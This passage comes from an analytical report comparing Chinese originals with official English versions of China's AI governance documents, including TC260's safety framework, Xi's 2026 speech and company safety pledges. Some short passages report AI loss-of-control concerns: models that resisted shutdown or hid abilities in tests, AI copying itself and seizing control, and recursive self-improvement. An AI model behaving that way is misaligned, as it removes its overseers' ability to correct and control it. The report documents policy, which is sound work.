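TC260's English is also softer because it presents the conduct as a possibility. It says "may use", then adds that this "can lead to" shortages. The Chinese of 3.0 states both as facts, without the word 可能 ("may"), which it does use in the nearby entry on computing power. The softer wording is more likely a habit of the genre than diplomatic caution. The English of 1.0 uses "may" or "can" for nearly every risk, since a risk is by definition something that might happen. This entry in English also keeps the word "maliciously", which a translator trying to be tactful would have softened first.

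个别 is also hard to translate. "Individual countries" is close to the dictionary meaning, but in English it sounds like "countries taken one by one". The Chinese suggests a few exceptions, and so implies that the offenders are isolated. "Certain countries" leaves them unnamed but doesn't convey that they are few. The Chinese text of 3.0 also uses the word in a box about 个别模型 ("individual models") that resisted being shut down or hid their abilities during tests. Its effect there is calming, because only a few models misbehaved, but it is political when the word is applied to countries. English would probably need "a handful of" in both cases.

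The English version of 1.0 also has a small double standard. It calls the foreign measures "export restrictions" but says Chinese companies supplying models abroad must "comply with export control requirements". The Chinese version of 3.0 calls the foreign measures 出口管制, the term in the name of China's own export control law. If the Chinese version of 1.0 does too, its translator translated one legal term in two ways and made the foreign controls look less lawful than the Chinese ones. This would be very subtle propaganda, so chance is the better explanation.

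The English Framework goes further on the United Nations than the Initiative, which supports only discussions about an institution for governing AI. In version 1.0, TC260 calls for efforts to "support the building of" such an institution within the UN framework. A diplomat looking for a Chinese commitment could quote this, but TC260 is a standards committee and can hardly commit China to founding a UN body.

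The emphasis had shifted by version 3.0, where the cooperation principle in the Chinese text names the World AI Cooperation Organization (世界人工智能合作组织) as an "authoritative, open" platform. Geopolitechs had predicted in 2025 that the new organization would represent China and its allies internationally, including at the UN.

### Loss of control

The Framework's statements about AI escaping human control attract the most attention abroad. On the day TC260 released version 3.0, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from researchers at the American company Anthropic had drawn attention in China. It also reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

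The list of risks in the English version of 1.0 ends with AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and finally "attempting to seize control from humans". Few Western governments had written anything so vivid in an official document by 2024. TC260's English does not appear to play down the danger, whereas the translator of the Initiative had changed the "fate" of humankind to its "future".

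Version 2.0 is more practical. Sheehan and Singer quote its English text on "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and on ensuring that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". "One-click control" looks like a word-for-word translation and is easy to overlook because it could describe any ordinary switch. Geopolitechs' summary of the same version uses "kill switches", which an English reader would understand at once.

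Control becomes a separate principle in version 3.0. The Chinese heading is 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, guard against loss of control"), which the English accurately translates as "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The Chinese text under the heading ends with the Initiative's requirement that AI "always remain under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

But "loss of control" has several meanings in these documents. The English version of 1.0 also uses it for what can happen to a car or a medical system after misuse or an outside attack. The English version of 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer quote it, refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning the spread of dangerous knowledge. The Chinese version of 3.0 uses 失控 for a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse. It also has a clearer phrase for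 the larger fear, 脱离人类控制 ("break away from human control").

Anyone who counts "loss of control" in the English version to measure China's concern about runaway AI will therefore include some mentions of industrial accidents. Searching the Chinese for both 失控 and 脱离人类控制 is more accurate, although searching for the longer phrase alone would miss the heading.

The English contents list of 3.0 contains a more damaging slip. The Chinese text divides AI risks into inherent, application and 衍生 ("derived") risks. Derived risks grow out of the wide use of AI, and the Chinese text gives escape from human control as an example. The English heading for this section is "Secondary safety risks from AI". The translator may have meant "secondary" in the sense of "following from something else", as in a secondary infection, but most people who skim a contents list will read it as "less important".

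### Catastrophe and self-improvement

Two of the strongest statements in 3.0 are short, and a translator could weaken either with one word. The first, a new aim in the opening principles, is to actively study 应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则, "consensus norms for responding to catastrophic AI risks". The English version of 1.0 has no similar aim in its principles, but it does include one to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", which the Chinese version of 3.0 no longer lists in its principles.

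The first principle has changed in the same direction. In the English version of 1.0, China will act promptly on risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. The Chinese version of 3.0 adds risks to 人类生存发展, "human survival and development", and moves national security from first place to third. The drafters probably changed their policy or emphasis between versions, because a translator of 1.0 would have had no reason to delete a mention of human survival while keeping one of AI seizing power.

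Sheehan and Singer use two phrases in discussing 2.0 that can be mistaken for its official wording. "Catastrophic risks" is their own heading for the subject, and "existential risks" is their translation of a Chinese professor, Hong Yanqing, who wrote that 2.0 brings such risks into policy. According to SESEC, the highest of the five levels on 2.0's official risk scale is "extremely serious risk". In 3.0, the official Chinese text has a clear counterpart to "catastrophic".

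The second statement is in the preface, where TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency, in which models and algorithms learn and optimize by themselves and achieve 自我递归提升. The term literally means "self-recursive improvement", and English-speaking researchers call it recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI, which then does the same. TC260 calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can anticipate and control.

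The two most important details in the Chinese are 已显现 ("has already shown") and 会否 ("whether or not"). The first treats self-acceleration as already under way, so translating it as "may show" would turn an observation into a forecast, as "may use" seems to have done with the supply chain. The second leaves the loss of control as an open question, so "will exceed" would be an equally serious overstatement. Readers can quickly check both in the English preface, which begins on page 49. Searching for "recursive self-improvement" is less reliable, because a translator who didn't know the research term might have written "self-recursive enhancement".

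Omitting this passage would not by itself prove that anyone meant to hide it from foreigners. The Chinese announcement that Xinhua carried mentions new trends and challenges but not recursive self-improvement or catastrophic risk, so most Chinese readers who saw only the announcement would have missed both.

In the preface, TC260 also says it wrote 3.0 partly to find the right answers to AI's four 时代之问, "questions of the era", but it doesn't list them. Chinese officials would know where to look for the questions, while a foreign reader needs a footnote even if the translation is faithful.

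### Spelling, grammar and mismatched terms

The English version translates 衍生安全风险 inconsistently. Section 2.3 of version 3.0 calls these "secondary safety risks", but section 3.3, on how to deal with them, calls them "derivative safety risks". An English reader could think that TC260 had identified one category of risks and then prescribed measures for another. The heading of section 4.4 misspells "management" in "measures for AI safety managment", and the table of contents, which lists all these headings, is titled "Content" instead of "Contents".

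The headings of the five principles are also grammatically inconsistent. The first is a command ("Be inclusive"), the second has no verb, and the other three begin with "Integrating", "Promoting" and "Ensuring". In version 1.0, all of the principles were commands. Someone seems to have revised that English text for a later edition and left the first heading unchanged.

The body of version 1.0 also contains errors, including "high-efficient", "systematical" and "Developers should strengthening data security". Two headings, "Risks of explainability" and "Risks of robustness", reverse the intended meaning, since the risk is having too little of each. The Chinese headings in 3.0 include the missing words, 不足 ("insufficient") and 不强 ("not strong"). The harm is slight because the English text under each heading makes the meaning clear.

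The misspelling could be the result of a deadline, since TC260 releases each edition in the same week of September, during an annual cybersecurity campaign, and the English version of 3.0 runs to more than 80 pages. But a rushed week in 2026 can't explain the mistaken heading "Content", which also appears above the contents list of 1.0, from 2024. More likely, no experienced English editor reads the finished file, which would fit TC260's position outside the main translation institutions.

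The English framework misspells "management" as "managment" in a heading, so the wording of a single phrase is not enough to show a hidden motive. A missing adverb may be deliberate in a text that a diplomat has polished, but here it could also be a mistake. A repeated choice, such as "safety" in 21 headings, is much better evidence of what TC260 intended.

### Old English in new editions

Comparing the headings of 1.0 and 3.0 shows what TC260 corrected and what it simply copied. The Chinese is that of 3.0.

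| Chinese | English of 1.0 | English of 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 包容审慎、确保安全 | Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety | Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety | Copied |
| 风险导向、敏捷治理 | Identify risks with agile governance | Risk-oriented and agile governance | Closer to the Chinese |
| 技管结合、协同应对 | Integrate technology and management for coordinated response | Integrating technology and management for coordinated response | New grammar only |
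| 开放合作、共治共享 | Promote openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits | Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits | New grammar only |
| 目录 | Content | Content | Error copied |

Only one of the five changes is a real improvement, and the translation of 衍生 has become worse. When Framework 2.0 introduced the third category of risks, SESEC reported it as "derivative risks", and China Daily still used "derivative" after the release of 3.0. Although this translation was already established, Framework 3.0 uses it in only one of the two headings.

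A change of personnel may be the reason. The national computer emergency response centre organized the drafting of 2.0, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the regulator's announcement. For 3.0, Xinhua names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre under the CAC. The new drafters may have brought in new translators, who reused some of the old English and translated the rest from scratch. If different people translated chapters 2 and 3, that could explain why one chapter has "secondary" and the other "derivative".

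The body text of 2.0 also reuses English from 1.0. While explaining how 2.0 deepens the treatment of catastrophic risk, Sheehan and Singer quote its countermeasure to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, but the same words are in 1.0. Version 1.0 also includes the risk that AI could help non-experts make such weapons, so 2.0 added detail to an existing concern.

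A translator who reuses wording from the earlier English edition may overlook a change in the Chinese. A better translation may also look like a new policy when the Chinese has not changed, as is probably the case with "Risk-oriented and agile governance". Anyone tracking how China's position has moved from one September to the next therefore has to compare the Chinese editions first.

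## Do later declarations and company pledges show the same pattern?

The later texts only partly follow the pattern. Official English versions since 2024 soften fewer accusations than the English version of the Global AI Governance Initiative did, largely because the Chinese originals contain fewer accusations against other countries. The differences are now mostly in how prominent safety is, and they show no steady trend in either direction.

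This section covers the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed that December, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The Declaration and the Action Plan both come from the World AI Conference, held every year in Shanghai. The section also covers two texts from July 2026, Xi Jinping's speech at that year's conference and the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. The glosses, grades and counts again come from a direct reading of the texts.

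### One formula from 2023 to 2026

The Chinese text of the Initiative, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for AI technology with more 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (literally safety or security, reliability, controllability and fairness). The table tracks these four nouns through the later texts.

| Text | Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable |
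| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | the same four nouns (inferred) | safety, reliability, controllability and fairness |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性 | safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | 安全、可靠、可控 | safe, secure and controllable |

The Declaration's Chinese wording is inferred from the Action Plan. In English, both documents use the same four nouns in the same order, in passages about realizing AI's potential through global cooperation, so the Chinese nouns very probably match too.

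The English therefore changed from "secure" to "safety" while the Chinese word stayed the same, and the dates suggest why. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the Initiative came out two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023. By mid-2024, "AI safety" was a common international term for the subject, so a translator in Shanghai had good reason to use it. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English version of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) uses "safety" eight times and keeps "security" for data, networks and protection against hacking, which is close to how English-speaking specialists divide the two words.

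The change from "equitable" to "fairness" is minor. "Equitable" suggests fair shares among countries, while AI researchers use "fairness" for the absence of bias in algorithms. 公平性 can mean either.

The Chinese verb also changed. Under the Initiative, countries should keep raising (提升) the four qualities, while under the Action Plan they should ensure (确保) them. Both English versions follow the Chinese, so the change came from the drafting, not the translation.

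By 2026, the Chinese formula no longer included fairness, and the English version also left out reliability. In the bilingual text of Xi's speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, controllable") becomes "safe, secure and controllable". The translator may have used both English words for 安全, as in the speech's preceding sentence, and dropped 可靠, or may have used "secure" for 可靠. The Action Plan matches "secure" with 可靠 in a sentence on the UN's Global Digital Compact, where 安全和可靠 appears in English as "safe, and secure". Either way, English readers don't learn that Xi also wants AI to work dependably.

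"Safety" did not simply replace "security" after 2023, either. The Initiative uses "security" throughout, while the Action Plan uses "safety" or "safe" for 12 of its 18 instances of 安全. But in Xi's speech, only two of the nine translations of 安全 include "safety" or "safe". The English *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) never uses the noun "safety", although it calls for the "safe deployment" of advanced models.

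Authorship may explain some of this, since the two texts where the preference for "security" is clearest in both languages are Xi's own initiative and speech. It can't explain the Chair's Statement, which is a conference document like the Declaration and the Action Plan.

### The Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published in English by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has thirteen points, mostly on practical matters such as computing infrastructure, data, standards and training. It is a close translation of the Chinese text that Xinhua released, and neither version has a clause that the other lacks. The table lists the clearest differences.

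| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English | Grade | English is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 也可以是……国际公共产品 | can also be an international public good | (is) an international public good | Degree | Stronger |
| 发展导向 | oriented towards development | aligning with development goals | Degree | Softer |
| 依托国际电信联盟 | relying on the International Telecommunication Union | support … the role of the International Telecommunication Union | Degree | Softer |
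| 严格遵守数据和隐私保护 | strictly comply with data and privacy protection | strictly enforce data and privacy protection | Substantive | Neither |
| 威胁信息共享 | sharing of threat information | sharing of information | Minor | Neither |
| 国际人工智能科学小组 | international AI scientific panel | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Substantive | Stronger |
| 各类主体共同参与 | joint participation of all kinds of actors | joint participation of relevant entities | Degree | Softer |

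The Chinese text of the Action Plan contains neither 反对 ("oppose") nor 恶意 ("maliciously"), so the translator had no accusations to tone down. The closest it comes to a complaint is a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which the English version keeps.

The difference in the first row matters most politically. If AI already *is* an international public good, a country that restricts exports of chips or models is withholding something that belongs to everyone. That argument is weaker if AI only *can be* one. The stronger English wording helps China's case, but grammar could account for it. The Chinese introduces the idea with a separate verb, whereas the English puts it at the end of a list governed by a single "is", where "can also be" would not fit.

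The English text probably calls the UN panel "Independent" because the word is part of the panel's English name, which a careful translator would use. The addition is less likely to be a concession, although it commits China in English to a quality that the Chinese doesn't mention. Readers of the Chinese text still aren't told that the panel is meant to be independent.

"Strictly enforce" is probably a slip, but it changes the duty of public bodies that use AI in hospitals, schools and transport. The Chinese text requires those bodies to obey the rules on data and privacy themselves, while the English requires somebody to enforce the rules, which could mean the same bodies policing others.

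The translator handled the same Chinese verb, 遵守, correctly in "complying with international law", where the Initiative has the vaguer "respect".

China again sent the text to the UN within days. The Spanish copy of its letter, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (United Nations, 2025), lists English as the original language, as the UN's copies of the Initiative do. The UN's other language versions were therefore probably translated from the English, which already describes AI as a public good.

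### Xi's speech of July 2026

The largest difference in Xi's speech concerns the balance between development and safety. The Chinese sentence is 中国始终坚持发展和安全并重, "China has always insisted on giving equal weight to development and safety". The official English is "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In the English, development is the context for safety rather than an equal aim. This substantive change makes China sound more cautious than it does in the Chinese.

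The translator of the speech could have used an established equivalent. The English version of the Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates the same phrase, 发展和安全并重, as "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chair's Statement, from the same conference as the speech, also refers to the "right balance between development and security". The change in the speech may have been meant to reassure foreign listeners, or the translator may have wanted a smooth opening to a paragraph that goes on to list China's laws, ethical principles and other safeguards.

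Elsewhere the English is less firm on safety. Xi calls for the world to 筑牢安全底线, "build a solid bottom line on safety". The official version translates this as "strengthen the line of security", which sounds more like a row of defences than a fixed limit. It keeps the statement that AI must always remain under human control and the call for measures against "loss of control".

The speech also lists the four "questions of the era" (时代之问) that TC260 mentions without explanation in the preface to version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. They ask:

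- how people should get along with machines that begin to think;
- how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions;
- how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics;
- how everyone can benefit when the divide between countries keeps widening.

An unofficial translation shows that two changes in the official English were unnecessary. The newsletter Sinocism edited a draft by the AI model Claude and published it as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026). In the question about algorithms, it uses "safety" where the official version uses "security". Its question about ethics is "how is governance to keep up?", which matches the Chinese. In the official English, the question is how to tackle ethical challenges "through adaptive governance", which turns a worry that governance may fall behind into a question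 about method and supplies part of the answer.

The official English version of Xi's speech translates 内生和衍生风险, "inherent and derived risks", as "inherent and secondary risks". Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework came out two months later, and its translator may have copied the word from the speech for the heading "Secondary safety risks from AI". If so, the heading looks less careless.

The official English keeps most of Xi's criticism of other countries. In both versions, he opposes "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Only one phrase is softer in English. In the Chinese, Xi says AI development should not be 某个国家的独奏, "a certain country's solo", which hints at a particular country. The English has "a solo performance by a single country", which could mean any country. Xinhua's English version of the speech uses the same wording.

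Two other phrases describe China's own role. In the Chinese, China keeps contributing 中国方案, "Chinese solutions", while in the English it contributes "to the global AI governance", which doesn't suggest that it offers a model of its own. But the English keeps 负责任大国 as "a responsible major country", the kind of self-description that Cai and Yang advised translators to avoid, so the translator probably wasn't trying to hide China's ambitions.

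### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi's speech came a day after 29 states signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Eight more had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most of the 37 states are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, so many of their officials will probably rely on a version other than the Chinese original.

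The agreement's English uses another formula. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reports that Article 2 commits members to promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". That is close to "safe, secure and trustworthy", from the title of a UN General Assembly resolution that the United States sponsored in March 2024. Familiar UN vocabulary is a sensible choice for a treaty open to every state. The wording is also weaker evidence of Chinese translation habits than the other texts, because 28 other governments agreed to it.

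The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' report of the ceremony, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), is closer to domestic Chinese usage. It describes the aim as healthy, orderly development "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction", which matches a Chinese slogan, 朝着有益、安全、公平方向健康有序发展, almost word for word. A Chinese state think tank had used the slogan a year earlier to describe the aims of the company pledge. The ministry's report uses "safe" for 安全, while the English version of Xi's speech that same week mostly used "security".

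Unlike the Initiative and the other texts, the agreement will bind its members, so a difference between its language versions could matter legally. Magliveras notes that the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications.

### What "AI safety and security" translates

The December 2024 company pledge is titled 人工智能安全承诺 in Chinese. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. An industry alliance led the effort under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the pledge. Both the pledge and its English version are therefore semi-official.

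That version promises "AI safety and security", as Alex Colville quotes it in an article for China Media Project. Both words translate 安全. Foreign writers who call the document the "Safety Commitments" keep only the first word.

CAICT and its partners released an expanded version in July 2025, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted it in both languages. The Chinese text, including the title, contains 安全 26 times. The English uses both "security" and "safety" in 15 of those places, only "security" in seven, only "safety" in three, and neither word in one.

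The translator seems to have used "security" for data and infrastructure, "safety" alone beside "reliability" and in the name of an organization, and both words, in varying order, nearly everywhere else. This is clumsier than TC260's use of "safety" in 21 headings, but a foreign company could work out which promises concern hackers. The method fails only with 安全治理, "governance of safety", which becomes "safety, security and governance", as if governance were a third subject.

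The introduction has a more revealing change. In the Chinese, self-discipline is essential for gaining 社会信任, "society's trust", but in the English it is "the trust of the international community". Neither grammar nor a fixed equivalent can explain this substantive difference, since "public trust" would have been an easy translation. Somebody apparently decided that the English was for foreigners and changed whose trust the companies want. In the English, the companies also promise to "ensure" that AI "always remains people-centered", while in the Chinese they promise only to promote this.

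### The safety network's two names

The group that launched the expanded commitments puts development before safety in its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), reverses the order.

The Chinese name puts development first, as party language usually does, for example in 发展和安全并重. The English name puts safety first, like the names of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up from late 2023, so foreign counterparts would recognize the group at once. The reversal is minor in that it doesn't change the literal meaning, but people see a name more often than any clause in a policy document. The founders must also have chosen the English name with some care, since the acronym depends on it.

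A less noticed difference is that the English name calls the group an "association", while the Chinese name calls it a "research network". A research network is a loose arrangement among institutes, but an association sounds like a single body with members and perhaps a common position. A foreign official who reads the English name could expect the group to speak for Chinese AI developers, which the Chinese name doesn't suggest.

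### Convergence or content control?

Singer and Colville disagree about what the companies' December pledge shows. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares it with the Seoul Commitments, which 16 mostly Western companies made at an AI summit in May 2024. Both groups promise to test their models by simulated attack (red-teaming), disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety teams. Some of the language is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, so the December pledge brought in 16 more Chinese companies.

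Singer also concedes that the two pledges differ in substance. The Seoul Commitments centre on red lines, levels of danger at which a company must act, while the Chinese pledge has more on data and infrastructure security and a specific provision on open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government trying to encourage AI after its crackdown on technology companies.

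Colville objects that similar words can hide different practices. In March 2025, Chinese regulators released AI safety standards that include red-teaming. The standards require companies to question their models about a list of 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to these standards, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Colville concludes that the companies probably understood "AI safety and security" in the same way, with political security first.

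Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's model named some. This is good evidence that the content rules affect answers to foreigners, but weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company can censor its chatbot and still test whether the model helps people build weapons.

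Singer and Colville are partly arguing about different things. Singer's "strong similarity" is between two documents, and in the article, "catastrophic risks" describes the aim of the Seoul Commitments. Colville summarizes this as a claim about shared thinking on catastrophic risk, which goes further than Singer's comparison. Colville's own claim is about what companies do when they test for 安全, and comparing documents can't settle that.

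The bilingual text of 2025 doesn't completely support either side. It doesn't mention socialist values or political content, and the only outputs its Chinese version calls "illegal" are leaks of trade secrets and private data, which the English version calls "unauthorized". But it also sets no clear red lines and doesn't mention losing control of AI. The closest it comes to a red line is a promise to set risk baselines that meet the company's "actual needs" (符合实际需求), which lets each company decide how strict to be. The English shortens this phrase to "realistic". The expanded version, however, moved towards Singer's reading by adding a commitment on frontier risks, including the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

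The English phrase "safety and security" makes Colville's concern harder to see because it leaves out the sense of 安全 that matters most to a Chinese company seeking permission to launch. The phrase is more faithful than either word alone, but neither word suggests control over what a chatbot may say about Taiwan.

Colville has the better argument on priorities. A company must register its model with the CAC and pass its content tests before it can legally launch the model in China, whereas the pledge is voluntary. The resemblance to Seoul still matters because, as Singer points out, voluntary recommendations from the same alliance have become regulation before, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT says it will work with the signatories on disclosure and on verifying their tests. Published results on weapons or loss of control would be better evidence for Singer's view than similar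 wording.

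## Which Chinese AI texts get no official English version?

Chinese state bodies publish English versions of their AI statements to other governments far more often than of the rules they enforce at home. This selection probably hides more from someone who reads only official English than all the wording changes in the Initiative and the Framework. A reader can find a missing clause by comparing the English version with the Chinese, but when a document has no English version, there is often no sign in official English that it exists.

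### A count of 40 documents

zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index, lists 40 Chinese documents on AI governance from July 2017 to October 2026. It offers a plain-English summary of any document that has no translation, so some evidently have none. It does not separate official translations from unofficial ones.

The table covers the eleven documents whose English text has a clear origin. "Diplomatic" means the document addresses foreign governments. This classification and the counts below come from a direct reading of the list.

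| Document | Date | Kind | English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | Domestic | Unofficial |
| Position paper on military uses of AI | December 2021 | Diplomatic | Official |
| Position paper on AI ethics | November 2022 | Diplomatic | Official |
| Measures for science and technology ethics reviews | September 2023 | Domestic | Unofficial |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI services | February 2024 | Domestic | Unofficial |
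| Guide to national AI standards | July 2024 | Domestic | Unofficial |
| Shanghai Declaration | July 2024 | Diplomatic | Official |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Domestic | Official |
| AI Capacity-Building Action Plan | September 2024 | Diplomatic | Official |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Diplomatic | Official |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Domestic | Official |

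The conclusion that these four texts have no official English version is partly an inference. Outside translators translated them, which they would have had little reason to do if the issuing body had already published its own English version.

Two of the other 29 documents are scholars' drafts of an AI law, which no state body issued. That leaves four diplomatic and 23 domestic texts of unsettled status. Some of them have unofficial English translations, including the 2023 measures on generative AI services. The newest texts, such as the State Council's opinions on AI and employment of 23 October 2026, are the most likely to have no full English translation of any kind.

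At least five of the nine diplomatic texts have official English versions, compared with two confirmed cases among the 29 domestic texts. The domestic share would reach that minimum only if at least 15 of the 23 unsettled texts had official English versions, which is very unlikely.

This result is partly to be expected, because a government writing to foreigners has to use a language they read. The two domestic exceptions, both editions of TC260's Framework, are more informative. TC260 also issued the generative AI requirements of February 2024, but their English version came from CSET, the Georgetown University centre, so the issuer can't explain why the Framework got an official English version. None of the seven texts with official English versions is binding.

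The index gives only a rough count. It leaves out the 2023 Initiative, Framework 2.0 and the guidelines on large models in government. If they were added, at least six of ten diplomatic texts and three of 31 domestic ones would have official English versions, so the gap would remain. The index also lists three domestic rules twice, as draft and final text, and few governments would translate a draft. Its labels don't reliably separate diplomatic from domestic texts, because it tags the 2025 Action Plan and the military position paper as "Domestic".

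At least one diplomatic text outside the index fits the pattern. The newsletter AI Safety in China links to both Chinese and English versions of the State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper on arms control. The white paper describes the risks at the intersection of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", so official translators do translate warnings about AI when a diplomatic text contains them.

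### The content-security standards

The most serious gap in official translation is the standards for generative AI, which set out how companies should control what a chatbot may say. English readers know these standards mainly through CSET's translations, which it reviewed in December 2025.

TC260's requirements of February 2024 list more than 30 risks. Regulators anywhere would recognize some of them, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright. Others are specific to China, and the document includes guidelines on answering questions about the country's political system and history. A draft national standard followed in May 2024. CSET finds that the draft addresses some cybersecurity problems but is mainly meant to stop models from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, bullying, hate speech, defamation and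 criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

Someone who reads only the official English Framework can learn from the phrases "illegal information" and "ideological security" that political control exists, but not that it works through rigorous labelling and sampling of training data and outputs. They would also miss the ordinary protections against bullying and defamation, which China would have no reason to hide.

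The rules also matter outside China. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the party's information control is embedded in Chinese models and spreads as other countries adopt them. If so, a ministry in Jakarta that installs a Chinese model is also affected by rules that it can probably read only in Chinese or in an unofficial English translation.

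Some of these standards have also been hard for most Chinese readers to get. China finalized three of them in April 2025 and published the full text of one two months later. As of 19 December, CSET had found no public full text of the other two, which cover data labelling and training data.

### Government offices and an ethics guideline

The Cyberspace Administration of China's guidelines on large models in government cover how officials should use AI. According to CSET's introduction, they encourage central and local offices to use it to speed up paperwork, make surveillance more effective and predict events such as market swings and natural disasters. Under the guidelines, lower levels of government should also use the same systems as the levels above them. Someone who read only the official English Action Plan would learn that China promotes AI in public services, but not that it encourages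 officials to use AI for surveillance.

"Surveillance" is CSET's word, however. The translated text lists "social governance" among the uses, a broad official term that covers policing and much else. Similarly, CSET's introduction to its translation of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a draft regulation on ethics reviews, refers to technology that might undermine "the Communist Party-led social order", where Article 2 has only "public order". Both glosses are defensible and probably help newcomers, but they are interpretations, so anyone quoting Chinese policy should quote the translated text instead.

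In the other, milder case, TC260 published a guideline on ethics and safety in AI applications on 19 May 2026 and explained it in Chinese on social media. The English version of the explanation is SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), which has a disclaimer that the Chinese prevails. The explanation lists nine principles, including respect for life, privacy, fairness and human control, and recommends that service providers collect as little data as possible and let people opt out.

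Most foreign regulators would approve of nearly all of this short text, so it would have been an obvious candidate for translation if TC260 chose texts by how good they looked abroad.

SESEC, a European standards office, translates 安全 (anquan) as "safety" in the title and "secure" in the closing slogan. TC260's own English switches between the two in a similar way. SESEC has no diplomatic motive for switching, so TC260 probably has none either.

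### The outside translators

Outside translators, who work at very different speeds, decide much of what English readers know about Chinese AI rules. DigiChina, a Stanford project, published the State Council's 2017 AI plan in English within two weeks. CSET took five weeks to publish its translation of the generative AI requirements of February 2024, almost seven months for the draft national standard, and about 19 months for the drafts on data labelling and training data. Those last two translations appeared in October and November 2025, about half a year after China had replaced the drafts with final standards. CSET could translate only the drafts because the final texts were unavailable.

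China released the final trial version of its ethics review rules in April 2026. According to CSET's page with the English draft, a translation of the final text is still under way.

Foreign translators are also selective. CSET's review covers the translations on generative AI safety and security that CSET considers its most noteworthy, and CSET takes requests from readers. An American policy centre will naturally find political censorship more noteworthy than a topic such as AI in weather forecasting, which has its own rules in the index. English readers therefore get one selection from Chinese diplomats and another from foreign analysts, and both include little of China's routine AI regulation.

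Research often cites official and unofficial English translations together. The footnotes of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that studies extreme AI risk, cite DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan and a Chinese government site's English version of Xi's 2026 speech. This is reasonable because each is probably the best English version available. But the footnotes give both the same standing, even though a Chinese state body has approved only the English wording of the speech.

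Good outside translators add information that official ones rarely would. The newsletter ChinAI translated a 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and rendered 安全 in the title as "Safety/Security". It also pointed out that CAICT's safety benchmark has categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but a May 2025 update reported results only on hallucination.

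AI now does part of this work. Sinocism, the newsletter that edited an AI draft of Xi's speech, did the same with a June issue of the party's theory journal, Qiushi (2026), and labelled the result "Translated by Claude, edited by Sinocism.com". The English version contains the full editor's note and summaries of the articles. Speed is less of a barrier when a model can draft a translation in minutes, but readers still have to know that the document exists.

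### The Qiushi essay on human survival

In November 2026 that journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), printed an unusually strong warning about AI. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", appeared on 16 November in issue 22. One sentence made it famous abroad. It reads, in a literal translation:

- 前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象: frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints;
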